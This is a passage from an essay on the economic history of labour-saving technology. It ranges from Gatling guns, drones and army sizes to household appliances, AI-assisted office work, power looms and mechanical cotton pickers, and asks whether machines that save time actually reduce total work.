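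Laws could also speed up the adoption of better equipment. In 1851 Belgium required its mines to use a lamp that could withstand a light draught. Britain had no such rule, and 60% of its safety lamps were still Davy lamps in 1868. In 1886 an explosion killed 38 people at Woodend Colliery, which still used Davy lamps. The Home Secretary then promised to tell inspectors to insist on replacing lamps wherever conditions made them dangerous. The death rate from firedamp explosions in British mines fell almost to zero only in the 1890s, nearly eighty years after the lamp's first trial.

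## Rapid-fire guns, drones and the demand for soldiers

In a letter of 15 June 1877, the inventor Richard Gatling explained why he had designed a rapid-fire gun in 1861, at the start of the American Civil War. In Indianapolis he had seen troops leave for the front and return wounded, sick or dead, and most of the dead had died of disease. In a passage printed by HistoryNet, he reasoned that a gun that let one man "do as much battle duty as a hundred" would "supersede the necessity of large armies", so fewer men would face battle and disease. Over the next forty years machine guns became far deadlier, and armies grew larger than ever.

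### What Gatling claimed

Gatling wrote the letter fifteen years after patenting the gun and had spent much of that time selling it, so he may have been justifying himself after the fact. His 1863 sales brochure argued instead that no troops would face such a weapon "when there is no chance of victory". But claims that the gun saved labour predate the 1877 letter. Marcot's *The Development of The Gatling Gun* quotes an advertisement from about 1864 promising that the gun needed only five to eight men and no supporting infantry. In 1872, Rogers's *The Gun of the Age* praised it for needing "the fewest number of men".

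None of these earlier texts mentions a wish to spare soldiers. Ten weeks after the letter, following that summer's strikes, Gatling's company offered guns to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad for use against rioters. The blog post *[O]ne Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013) reproduces the offer. Gatling's own word is the only evidence for the humane motive, though the offer does not prove that he made it up later.

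The figure of a hundred was also too high. The first model fired up to 200 rounds a minute, while a soldier with a muzzle-loading rifle managed about three. The gun therefore matched the fire of about 67 soldiers, or 8 to 13 for each member of its crew.

### Armies and casualties up to 1918

About 3 million men served in the American Civil War, and between 620,000 and 750,000 died. The German states mobilised about 1.2 million men against France in 1870, and Germany mobilised 3.8 million in August 1914. Across all countries, more than 65 million people served in the First World War and over 9 million soldiers died. By then, automatic guns that used their own recoil to reload had replaced Gatling's hand-cranked design.

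Machine guns did not create these mass armies. Revolutionary France had about 750,000 men under arms in 1794, and Napoleon took some 600,000 into Russia in 1812, when armies still fought with muskets. In 1914 a British battalion of about 1,000 men had only two machine guns. Conscription had given the continental powers millions of trained reservists, and railways could move and supply them. Nationalism also helped. More than 2 million British men volunteered before Britain introduced conscription in 1916.

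In 2014 Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared these explanations using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made armies much larger, but found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point. They also found that armies shrank in the late twentieth century, when states could strike precisely from a distance. Military technology can therefore reduce the number of soldiers, as Gatling hoped.

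Machine guns probably caused a smaller share of First World War casualties than many people assume. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2025) repeats a claim that they caused 92%. In a British sample of more than 200,000 wounds, shells and mortar bombs caused 59%, and bullets, including rifle bullets, caused only 39%.

The guns did replace some infantry. In early 1918 the British army was short of men and cut most of its divisions from twelve infantry battalions to nine, after giving each battalion many more light machine guns. But it used the men this freed to keep its divisions fighting and sent none of them home.

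In colonial wars, small forces with rapid-fire guns could defeat much larger ones. American Heritage reports that in 1882, 370 British troops with a few Gatlings captured Alexandria in Egypt and held it for four days. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 25,000 with machine guns, artillery and gunboats killed some 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Gatling's prediction came true for the invaders, but the guns also made conquest easier, which gave them less reason to avoid it. Steamships, quinine against malaria and locally recruited soldiers made conquest easier too. The advantage could disappear when the defenders also had modern weapons, as in Ethiopia's defeat of Italy in 1896.

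### Why better weapons need not shrink armies

Economists often model war as a contest, following Gordon Tullock. Suppose two equal states fight over a prize worth 400 and each soldier costs 1. A state's fighting power is its number of soldiers multiplied by their effectiveness, and its chance of winning is its share of the total fighting power. Each state then does best by fielding 100 soldiers.

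If two states each have 100 soldiers and a new gun makes every soldier ten times as effective, each state could match its old fighting power with 10. But a state that cut its army to 10 would almost certainly lose to one that kept 100. Both therefore keep 100, and their fighting power rises tenfold. Each state was expected to save 90 soldiers but saves none, so the rebound is 100%.

If only one state has the gun, each side fields about 33 soldiers, and the state with the gun wins ten times out of eleven. This resembles the colonial wars more than the First World War.

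In this model, armies grow only if the prize becomes more valuable or soldiers become cheaper to raise. If conscription and railways halve the cost of a soldier, each state fields 200 soldiers. The model supports the view that machine guns did not cause mass armies, but also explains why the guns did nothing to prevent them.

It leaves out how long a war lasts. Weapons that favour the defender can prolong the fighting, and armies must then keep replacing their losses. An army of 100,000 that loses 5% of its strength each month needs 60,000 replacements a year to stay the same size.

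### Bloch's forecast of stalemate

Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway financier in the Russian Empire, predicted such a war in his six-volume *The Future of War* (1898). He studied the range and rate of fire of modern rifles and artillery and concluded that entrenched defenders could stop almost any frontal attack. "Everybody will be entrenched in the next war," he told the British journalist W. T. Stead. Bloch expected armies of millions to fight without a decisive battle until hunger, bankruptcy and revolution ended the war.

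Much of what Bloch predicted happened. Trenches fixed the western front from late 1914 until 1918, food ran short in Germany and Austria-Hungary, and revolutions broke out in Russia and Germany. But he also argued that such a war had become impossible as a rational policy, and hoped that governments would recognise this. He underestimated how long they could keep armies supplied by borrowing, raising taxes and rationing food. He also did not foresee how armies would eventually break through trenches. The eastern front remained much more mobile than the western front.

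Bloch foresaw the direction of the change and roughly its size, but not its timing. His evidence came from weapons already in use, so military planners could have reached the same conclusion. They had more evidence from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which both sides used trenches and machine guns. Many European observers noted the heavy losses, but because Japanese infantry attacks had succeeded, they concluded that determined troops could still advance under fire.

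### Do remote weapons make force more likely?

If a government expects to lose fewer soldiers, it may use force in disputes it would otherwise have left alone. Suppose a government faces ten disputes and would accept 10 deaths among its own soldiers to win the least important, 20 for the next, and so on up to 100. If each intervention kills 75 of its soldiers, it intervenes in three. If drones cut that number to 15, it intervenes in nine. Deaths among its soldiers fall from 225 to 135, but if each intervention also kills 200 people on the other side, deaths there rise from 600 to 1,800. An assessment that counted only the government's own soldiers would show that drones reduced deaths.

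American drone strikes offer some support. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under President George W. Bush and 563, mostly by drones, under Barack Obama. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not need approval from Congress under the War Powers Resolution, partly because it involved no ground troops and little risk of American casualties. In survey experiments by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, Americans were somewhat more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops.

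The strike counts alone do not establish that drones led Obama to order more strikes, because nobody can observe how many he would have ordered without them. Drones were becoming more capable and numerous, and the United States was also changing its methods against armed groups. Some drone strikes probably replaced raids or attacks by crewed aircraft, which also put few American lives at risk.

Drones may also make it easier to stop a conflict from growing. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people in response to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In war games that Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, players were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft, but retaliated less when the other side shot down a drone. Cheap remote weapons could therefore lead to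 more small uses of force without more large wars.

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is consistent with this. Both countries used drones in large numbers, along with missiles and artillery, but neither launched a ground invasion. Both also have nuclear weapons, which gave them a much stronger reason for restraint.

The argument assumes that leaders care about losing soldiers. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with well over 100,000 troops and has kept fighting despite enormous losses, so the prospect of casualties did not prevent that war.

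### Wages, resources and recruits

Technology can also affect violence through the labour market. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) studies about 900 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005, during a civil war between guerrillas, paramilitaries and the government. It compares coffee, which takes a lot of labour to grow, with oil, which takes mostly capital to extract.

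| Price change | Additional violence in the average affected municipality |
|---|---|
| Coffee down 68%, 1997–2003 | Guerrilla attacks +4%, paramilitary attacks +7%, clashes +8%, casualties +6% |
| Oil up 137%, 1998–2005 | Paramilitary attacks +13% where companies produced oil, +27% where they transported it |

The fall in coffee prices lowered wages, which made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. The rise in oil prices increased municipal revenue, which gave those groups more to steal. World markets largely set both prices, so local violence is unlikely to have caused the changes. Dube and Vargas (2013) also used satellite images to check whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and found that this did not explain the result.

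Their model, adapted from earlier work by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, lets people choose between ordinary work and joining an armed group. Let *n* be the number who join, *S(n)* the share of output they steal, *L* the labour force, *K* the amount of capital, *w* the wage and *r* the return on capital. People keep switching until both choices pay the same, which gives

*n ÷ S(n) = L + K × (r ÷ w)*

Each additional fighter adds less to the share stolen than the one before, so the left side grows as more people join. The number of fighters therefore rises whenever *r* rises relative to *w*.

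If AI lowered wages and raised the return on capital or natural resources, the model would predict more recruits. Suppose the labour force and capital are both 100, wages and the return on capital start out equal, and the share stolen grows with the square root of the number of fighters. If 4 in every 100 people fight at first, a 20% fall in wages and a 20% rise in the return on capital would raise that to 6.25.

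This is only an illustration. The Colombian study measured temporary price changes in a country that already had armed groups to join, and a permanent change in technology could have different effects. AI might also make goods cheaper, so a lower wage would buy as much as before. Governments could tax the owners of capital to support people who lose income, and armed groups could replace recruits with drones.

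Later research supports the finding for oil more firmly than for crops. In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) combined 88 estimates from 37 studies of commodity prices. They found no average effect across all commodities. Higher oil prices increased conflict, and the 13 estimates for oil agreed closely. Higher farm prices reduced conflict on average in these studies, but when they allowed the true effect to differ between places, the effect was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

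They also found that higher prices for minerals dug by hand increased conflict slightly, even though this work needs a lot of labour. This is probably because armed groups can easily steal and carry diamonds and gold. Commercial mining showed no clear effect, though only four estimates covered it. These findings suggest that AI's demand for minerals dug by hand could be more dangerous than new data centres, which are valuable but hard to loot.

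### Fewer soldiers at the front in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best current evidence on whether machines reduce the need for soldiers. People still control most of its drones remotely, and AI helps some drones find or follow targets. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites a French institute's estimate that drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025.

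Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. This does not show that 12 are enough, since many front-line units had only 50% to 60% of their intended strength and analysts put the army's overall shortage at 300,000. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, explains that Ukraine relied on drones to make up for poor recruitment, and that the thin defences let small groups of Russian soldiers slip through. Because a shortage of soldiers led to greater use of drones, the small number at the front cannot be read simply as labour saved.

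Russia copied Ukraine's drone tactics, which reduced Ukraine's advantage, as the contest model would predict. Watling also found that Russia had become more dependent on infantry to gain ground. In CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan reports that nearly every Ukrainian brigade had one or two drone battalions but still kept three to five infantry battalions. Ryan concludes that drones extend what soldiers can do but cannot replace a soldier holding ground. In the two-step example's terms, machines have taken over much of the killing, and holding territory is the remaining manual step.

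Ground robots have replaced more human work, mainly by carrying supplies and wounded soldiers. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports 7,511 such missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots sent to fetch him were destroyed before the seventh brought him back. Rescue teams on foot would have risked their lives on each attempt.

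But some of this work exists because drones force units to scatter and dig in. Those units need more batteries, building materials and electronic equipment, which are harder to deliver under attack. Counting the missions therefore overstates how much work the robots have removed compared with a war without drones.

Ukraine reports that its casualties fell by 25% in six months. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine’s Top General Says* attributes the fall partly to changes among officers and in how assault regiments operate. Robots may also have contributed, but the reported figures do not separate their effect from that of other causes.

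### Which soldiers die

Russian losses have risen. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* cites Ukrainian military figures of 68,104 killed and wounded in November 2026 and 449,404 since January. These figures come from only one side. Drones are not the only cause of the increase. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian corps that partly blames rigid orders and deadlines, which prevent junior commanders from stopping failed attacks.

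ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) attributes 302,000 Russian casualties to drones by late October. That is about 79% of the total reported for January to October. Russia has not responded by using fewer soldiers, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia Just Lost Nearly 23,000 Troops in 10 Days* reports that it has expanded covert mobilisation. Ukraine also has to compel people to fight. In January 2026 its defence minister said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and 2 million men were avoiding mobilisation. Soldiers who cannot legally refuse or leave are doing coerced labour, and drones have not removed the demand for it.

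The danger also reaches further behind the front. Ryan found that vehicles could barely move within 15 kilometres of the front, so infantry had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. People who carry supplies or evacuate the wounded now face attack along the whole route, so replacing them with robots can save many lives.

Drone operators work further back than infantry, but both armies hunt them. Russia's Rubicon units specialise in finding Ukrainian operators. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian corps attacked every Rubicon position it found, with no limit on the number of drones it used. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Wipes Out Base of Russia's Elite Rubicon Drone Unit* reports up to 100 casualties among operators in a single strike. Neither army publishes deaths by job, so it is unclear whether operators are safer than the infantry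 they support.

More capable ground robots could change this. ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026), citing Forbes, says they might eventually take over up to a third of infantry tasks at the front. Whether the army would then need a third fewer infantry depends on how Russia responds and how much ground Ukraine tries to hold or retake.

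## Household appliances, office AI and rising standards

Armies kept their soldiers when guns improved because their opponents got the same guns. Housework has no opponents or paying customers, but the time machines save can still be filled with more work. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household appliances made American housewives' work much less exhausting but not much shorter. Recent studies suggest that something similar may be happening to office workers who use AI.

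### Promises of leisure

In a 1912 interview quoted at the start of *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005), Thomas Edison predicted that electricity would make the housewife "a domestic engineer" and free much of her energy for "broader, more constructive fields". In 1920 the Ladies' Home Journal claimed that appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week. *The Household Equipment Revolution* (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, 2024) also reproduces a 1930s advertisement in which a Dublin shop promised the "Mistress of the Home" time "to rest and read".

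The home economist Hildegarde Kneeland doubted that this leisure existed. In the 1920s she and her colleagues at the US Department of Agriculture persuaded more than 2,000 homemakers, mostly middle-class, to keep diaries for a week. The homemakers averaged slightly over 51 hours of housework, and a third did more than 56. The USDA quotes Kneeland's reply to talk of the modern "lady of leisure": "If this be part-time work, what, one may ask, would be full-time?" The diaries showed that housewives were still busy, but not whether they had been busier before. Many of the farm women also had no electricity.

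In 1918, General Electric advertised the vacuum cleaner as better than a maid because it would not quit, get drunk or demand higher wages. This was a clue to what would happen, because a household that replaced its maid with a vacuum cleaner would still need someone to push it.

### Where the saved time went

Cowan's book explains that husbands and children used to do much of the heavy work, such as chopping wood and carrying water. Gas stoves and piped water removed these chores but left cooking, cleaning and laundry to the mother. Families also lost paid help. In Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, Cowan reports that the number of American household servants fell from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew. The rate fell from 91 to 58 servants per thousand households.

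Other work moved back into the home. Before electric washing machines, many families, including some poor ones, paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. Once a family owned a machine, the housewife did the washing. Cars had a similar effect, as grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the door and women drove to them instead. By 1974 women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. Such changes can reduce total labour in the economy while increasing the housewife's share of it.

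Finally, standards rose. Families moved into larger homes and vacuumed their rugs every week instead of beating them twice a year. They changed both bed sheets each week rather than one, and teenagers put on clean underwear every day.

A test from 1945–46 gives a rough idea of how much time electrical equipment could save on laundry. A government agency that promoted rural electricity timed farm women before and after they got the equipment. One of them, Mrs Verett, needed about 8.5 hours to wash and iron 38 pounds of laundry before, and 2.4 hours once she had running hot water and an electric washer, dryer and iron, a saving of 71%. If the average housewife had saved as much and washed no more than before, her weekly laundry time would have fallen from 5.8 hours in 1925 to about 1.7. By Cowan's figures, it was 6.2 hours in 1964. The rebound was therefore about 110%, and she must have been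 doing almost four times as much laundry as in 1925. This calculation relies on one woman's results and assumes that by 1964 everyone had equipment like hers. If the typical saving was smaller, the amount of laundry grew by less, but the rebound was still above 100% because weekly hours rose.

### What the time diaries show

In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared diaries from the 1920s with surveys from the 1960s. Vanek concluded that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as their counterparts had half a century earlier. Employed women spent much less.

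Full-time housewives were a shrinking group, however, so their hours could stay the same while the average for all women fell. Cowan puts housework at 50 to 60 hours a week for full-time housewives and 35 for employed housewives. Between 1950 and 1980 the share of married women in the labour force rose from a quarter to a half. If full-time housewives had worked 55 hours and employed housewives 35 throughout, the average for all married women would still have fallen from 50 hours to 45.

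Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, avoided this problem by combining old diaries from different parts of the population with modern surveys. The table compares Ramey's results with Vanek's and with the much steeper fall that Greenwood and colleagues cite.

| Source | Who and what it covers | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Vanek | Women without paid jobs, all housework | 52 in 1924, 55 in the 1960s |
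| Ramey | Women of prime working age, all housework and childcare | Down 6 from 1900 to 1965, down another 12 by 2005 |
| Ramey | Men of prime working age, all housework and childcare | Up 13 from 1900 to 2005 |
| Greenwood and colleagues | Average household, only meals, laundry and cleaning | 58 in 1900, 18 in 1975 |

Ramey disputes the fall from 58 hours to 18. The estimates differ partly because the series showing that fall leaves out childcare and shopping, which grew. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, re-examined many of the original government diaries and found that rural women's cooking and cleaning had fallen steadily over 85 years, while childcare and shopping had offset part of the fall. They consider Vanek's claim refuted. They attribute most of these shifts to changes in behaviour, partly due to appliances, rather than to smaller families or paid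 jobs. Not all the new work came from appliances. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, links rising expectations of parents to smaller families and growing inequality.

Ramey's series, the best guide to women as a whole, shows a saving of 6 hours by 1965, against the 18.5 that the Ladies' Home Journal had promised. If appliances were the only cause, that would be a rebound of about two thirds. The evidence therefore suggests a large rebound in women's housework, but not backfire. Women who had previously employed servants were the most likely to have ended up with more work.

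### Households with and without appliances

A more direct test is to compare households that own an appliance with households that do not. Michael Bittman, James Mahmud Rice and Judy Wajcman did this with an Australian survey from 1997 and found that appliances rarely reduced women's housework and were sometimes associated with more of it. Gershuny (2004), in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, replied that differences between households do not show what happens when a household buys a machine. A family with four children, for example, has more washing to do and therefore more reason to own a washing machine.

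Assaad and Ragab (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women’s Unpaid Care Work in Egypt*. Of the nine appliances they studied, only stoves were consistently associated with less housework. But almost 95% of Egyptian households have a stove, so the result depends on a small and probably unusual minority without one.

A subsidy provides a better comparison because it changes who can afford the machines. Tewari and Wang (2021) studied a Chinese rebate on refrigerators, washing machines and other appliances for rural households. Eligible households bought more of them, and women then did significantly less housework and more paid work. Piped water can also save time. A research review cited by Assaad and Ragab found that better water supplies saved households an average of 76 minutes per day, though estimates ranged from almost nothing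 to three and a half hours.

These results do not contradict Cowan. The Chinese study measured what happened soon after purchase, in places where many families had few appliances, whereas American standards of cleanliness rose over decades.

### Did appliances let women take paid work?

Greenwood and colleagues argue that appliances freed women to take paid work. As appliance prices fall in their model, each household decides when to buy and whether the wife should take a job. The model produces a rise of 51 percentage points in women's labour force participation over the twentieth century. Better household technology alone accounts for 28 of those points and the narrowing pay gap alone for 10. Much of the remainder comes from the interaction of the two, since higher pay attracts more women into jobs when housework takes less time.

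The main version of the model assumes that a household with modern appliances needs a fixed and much smaller number of hours of housework, which Cowan denies. When the model lets households choose their hours, appliances still explain slightly more than half of the observed rise. But a simulation can only show that appliances could have had this effect. Ideas for India summarises the rival explanation, that social norms and the nature of jobs changed.

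Survey evidence has not settled whether household appliances increased women's paid work. *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, by Daniele Coen-Pirani and co-authors, found that they did, using American census data from 1960 and 1970. To separate cause from effect, it predicted whether a married woman owned an appliance from how common that appliance was among single women in her state. Assaad and Ragab describe a later test of this method on Brazilian data, in which replacing washing machines with televisions gave similar results. Since televisions do not do housework, the method was probably measuring the effect of something else about the places where people owned more goods.

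Cowan's position is closer to Greenwood and colleagues' than the titles suggest. She argued that most women took jobs because they needed the money, but that appliances let them work without ruining their health. Vaccines and antibiotics also helped by ending the weeks of nursing that a child's illness had required. Both sides can therefore accept that cooking and cleaning became quicker, that employed women did less housework, and that full-time housewives' total hours hardly fell, but they disagree about how many women would have taken jobs without the appliances.

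### Hours and workload among AI users

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) analysed the time diaries of American workers from 2004 to 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure, especially after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They gave up time with other people rather than time in front of screens. Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to higher productivity, closer monitoring and worse outside options, and it was stronger where workers had little bargaining power. But occupational exposure does not show who used AI, and the data end only a year after ChatGPT appeared. The pandemic also changed working hours in many of the same office jobs.

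From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied AI use at an American technology company with about 200 employees. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that they observed people at work two days a week and interviewed about forty. The company offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. According to ITPro, employees nevertheless worked faster, for longer and on a wider range of tasks. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' description of people running several AI agents at once and reviving "long-deferred tasks" because AI could handle them in the background.

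Some of the extra work came from colleagues, much as laundry once sent out to a laundress had moved into the home. Product managers and designers began to write code, and engineers then spent time checking it. The study explains well how saved time can fill with other work. But it covers one firm where everyone had access to AI, so it has no comparison group and cannot measure the size of the effect.

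Larger studies have found time savings or no change in working hours. Eleanor Dillon and co-authors (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, gave an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents to a random subset of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. In the second half of the six-month experiment, those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or type of tasks. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to employment records. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but their recorded hours did not change. The sample was large enough to rule out a change of more than about 2%.

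The experiment by Dillon and co-authors is the strongest evidence that AI saves time at first. But the assistant went to individuals, so managers had little reason to expect more from whole teams. The Danish records may also miss unpaid evening work by salaried staff. Hours could therefore still rise once everyone has the tools and expectations adjust, though the evidence for this is so far weaker than for the initial savings.

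### Why estimates from product markets miss the effect

Suppose an analyst writes five reports a week and each takes eight hours. AI cuts the time per report to five hours, which should reduce the working week from 40 hours to 25. If the manager now expects eight reports, the analyst still works 40 hours, a rebound of 100%. If the manager expects ten, the week grows to 50 hours and the rebound is 167%.

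This can happen even if the firm's customers pay no less and buy no more. The reports may be internal, and a salaried analyst costs the same for 50 hours as for 40. The price elasticity of demand for the firm's products could alone be used to predict whether it would sell more, but not whether its analysts would get their 15 hours back.

Economists could treat the time per load of laundry as its price. If Mrs Verett's saving was typical, the time fell by 71% and the amount of laundry rose 3.7-fold, which gives an elasticity of just over 1. But that figure combines washing that families added because it had become easier, washing they added because their neighbours did, and washing that laundresses used to do. Only the first is a response to the time saved per load. Higher standards of cleanliness would have added work even if the machines had never improved again.

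To predict this effect, an assessor would need to know who decides what happens to the saved time, whether workers can refuse extra tasks, and which colleagues or paid services the technology will replace. Tracking hours for several years, including evening work, would show whether higher expectations had used up the saved time. A short trial, like the government's laundry test, mainly measures the time saved on a fixed amount of work.

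## Power looms and mechanical cotton pickers, which removed the manual work

The cotton gin still required people to pick the cotton, and the vacuum cleaner still required someone to push it. Sometimes a later machine takes over the remaining manual work. Earlier machines had increased demand for the work of British handloom weavers and American cotton pickers for decades, but power looms almost eliminated the weavers' work in the nineteenth century, and mechanical pickers did the same to cotton picking by hand in the twentieth.

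### The rise and fall of handloom weaving

Cotton fibre is spun into yarn, which is then woven into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but only 300 with the newest machines by about 1795. People still wove by hand, mostly at home, so cheap yarn created a boom in weaving. The trade was easy to learn and needed little money to start, and many former spinners took it up. In its best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

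Then factories began to use power looms. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. The table uses estimates that G. H. Wood published in 1910. Earnings are in old pence, with 240 to the pound, and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers (spinning and weaving) | Handloom weaver's weekly earnings |
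|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75 (1830) |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

Weavers' earnings fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, but in 1820 factories still employed only 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 worked at handlooms. The power loom is therefore unlikely to have caused most of this early fall. The number of handloom weavers grew by 30% over the same years, and competition among them probably drove down the rates that merchants paid. Acemoglu and Johnson give the power loom a larger role, but they also quote the historian E. H. Hunt, who dated its decisive effect on wages to after 1820.

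A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income could buy, averaging flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The amount fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. The weavers were asking for help at the time and may have exaggerated their poverty, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

Even so, the number of handloom weavers did not fall until the 1830s. Some stayed because they disliked factory discipline and wanted to control their own hours. Many also had no other work to go to, because cotton factories grew too slowly before the 1820s to absorb them and mostly hired women and children, who were cheaper. The industry as a whole employed about 455,000 people in 1862, compared with 366,000 in 1820, but few of the new jobs can have gone to people who had become weavers in the boom.

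### Ricardo's change of mind

On 16 December 1819, the economist David Ricardo, who had entered Parliament that year, told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour", according to Hansard. He argued that if manufacturers made too much cloth, they would move their capital into something else. In the same speech, however, he said the country needed more demand for labour.

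Two years later Ricardo withdrew the claim. In a new chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he wrote that replacing workers with machinery was "often very injurious" to them. His example is a capitalist who owns £7,000 of buildings and equipment and spends £13,000 a year on wages. One year, half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of food and other necessities. After taking the usual £2,000 in profit, the capitalist has only £5,500 left to pay wages. The capitalist still makes £2,000 in profit the following year, but more than half of the workers lose their jobs.

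In this example, the jobs disappear because the owner has put money that used to pay wages into a machine. The result does not depend on how buyers respond to a lower price, as it does in the two-step example. Ricardo admitted that real inventions spread gradually and that he had made the machine appear suddenly to clarify the principle. He also expected cheaper goods to let owners save and invest more, which would eventually restore the demand for labour.

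Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He joined a committee on poor relief in 1819, and that August soldiers attacked a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry. The explanation is plausible, but no document confirms it, and the new chapter does not mention power looms. The economist John Barton had argued in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, but Ricardo rejected the argument at the time.

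### The Rust brothers and the cotton picker

Inventors tried for decades to build a machine that could pick cotton. The bolls on a single plant open at different times, so a machine had to pull out the ripe fibre without damaging the rest. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* describes a 1924 contest near Dallas between an experienced hand picker and a mule-drawn machine with four men tending its four hoses. After an hour the hand picker was more than 50 yards ahead and had picked cleaner cotton.

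John and Mack Rust picked cotton as boys in Texas. Matthews writes in *Rust and Boll* that John remembered cotton sticking to his fingers when it was wet with dew. The brothers built a machine with moistened spindles, rods that reached into the plant and drew out the fibre. In 1931 it picked a bale in a day, which took one person about 15 days. In 1933 it picked five bales in a day.

Sharecroppers, who farmed part of a landowner's estate for a share of the crop, picked much of the cotton in the South. After a magazine article publicised the mechanical picker in 1935, the Jackson Daily News in Mississippi raised the prospect of 500,000 Black people being idle in the state and said the machine should be "sunk into the Mississippi river". The magazine Christian Century predicted that displaced workers would move north in far greater numbers than before.

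The Rusts were socialists and shared the concern about unemployment. They considered leasing the machine only to planters who paid a minimum wage, used no child labour and accepted unions, but realised this would create a market for a rival machine without such conditions. In 1938 they set up a foundation to spend the profits on helping displaced sharecroppers. There were no profits, because the machine was not durable enough for mass production and the company soon went bankrupt.

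Low wages also discouraged the use of mechanical pickers. In 1940 Mississippi planters paid 57 cents for each 100 pounds of cotton picked, while International Harvester, a large maker of farm machinery, estimated that a machine became worthwhile only at about $2.50, more than four times as much. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation. Conscription and factory jobs then drew people away from the fields. Pay for picking had reached $2.80 by 1948, the year International Harvester began selling a spindle picker.

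The costs in the table come from *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) and are in cents per pound of cleaned cotton, at 1960 prices. The dates come from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008).

| Region | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 | Machines pass 10% of the harvest | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 | 1951 | 11 |
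| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 | 1960 | 9 |

Western growers had three times as many hours of suitable harvest weather as those in the Delta and five times as many as those in the Southeast, so each of their machines did more work. Weeds were also a greater problem in the humid South. Even growers there who owned a picking machine needed people to thin and weed the crop by hand until herbicides replaced that work in the late 1950s.

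### Did machines push workers out, or did better jobs pull them away?

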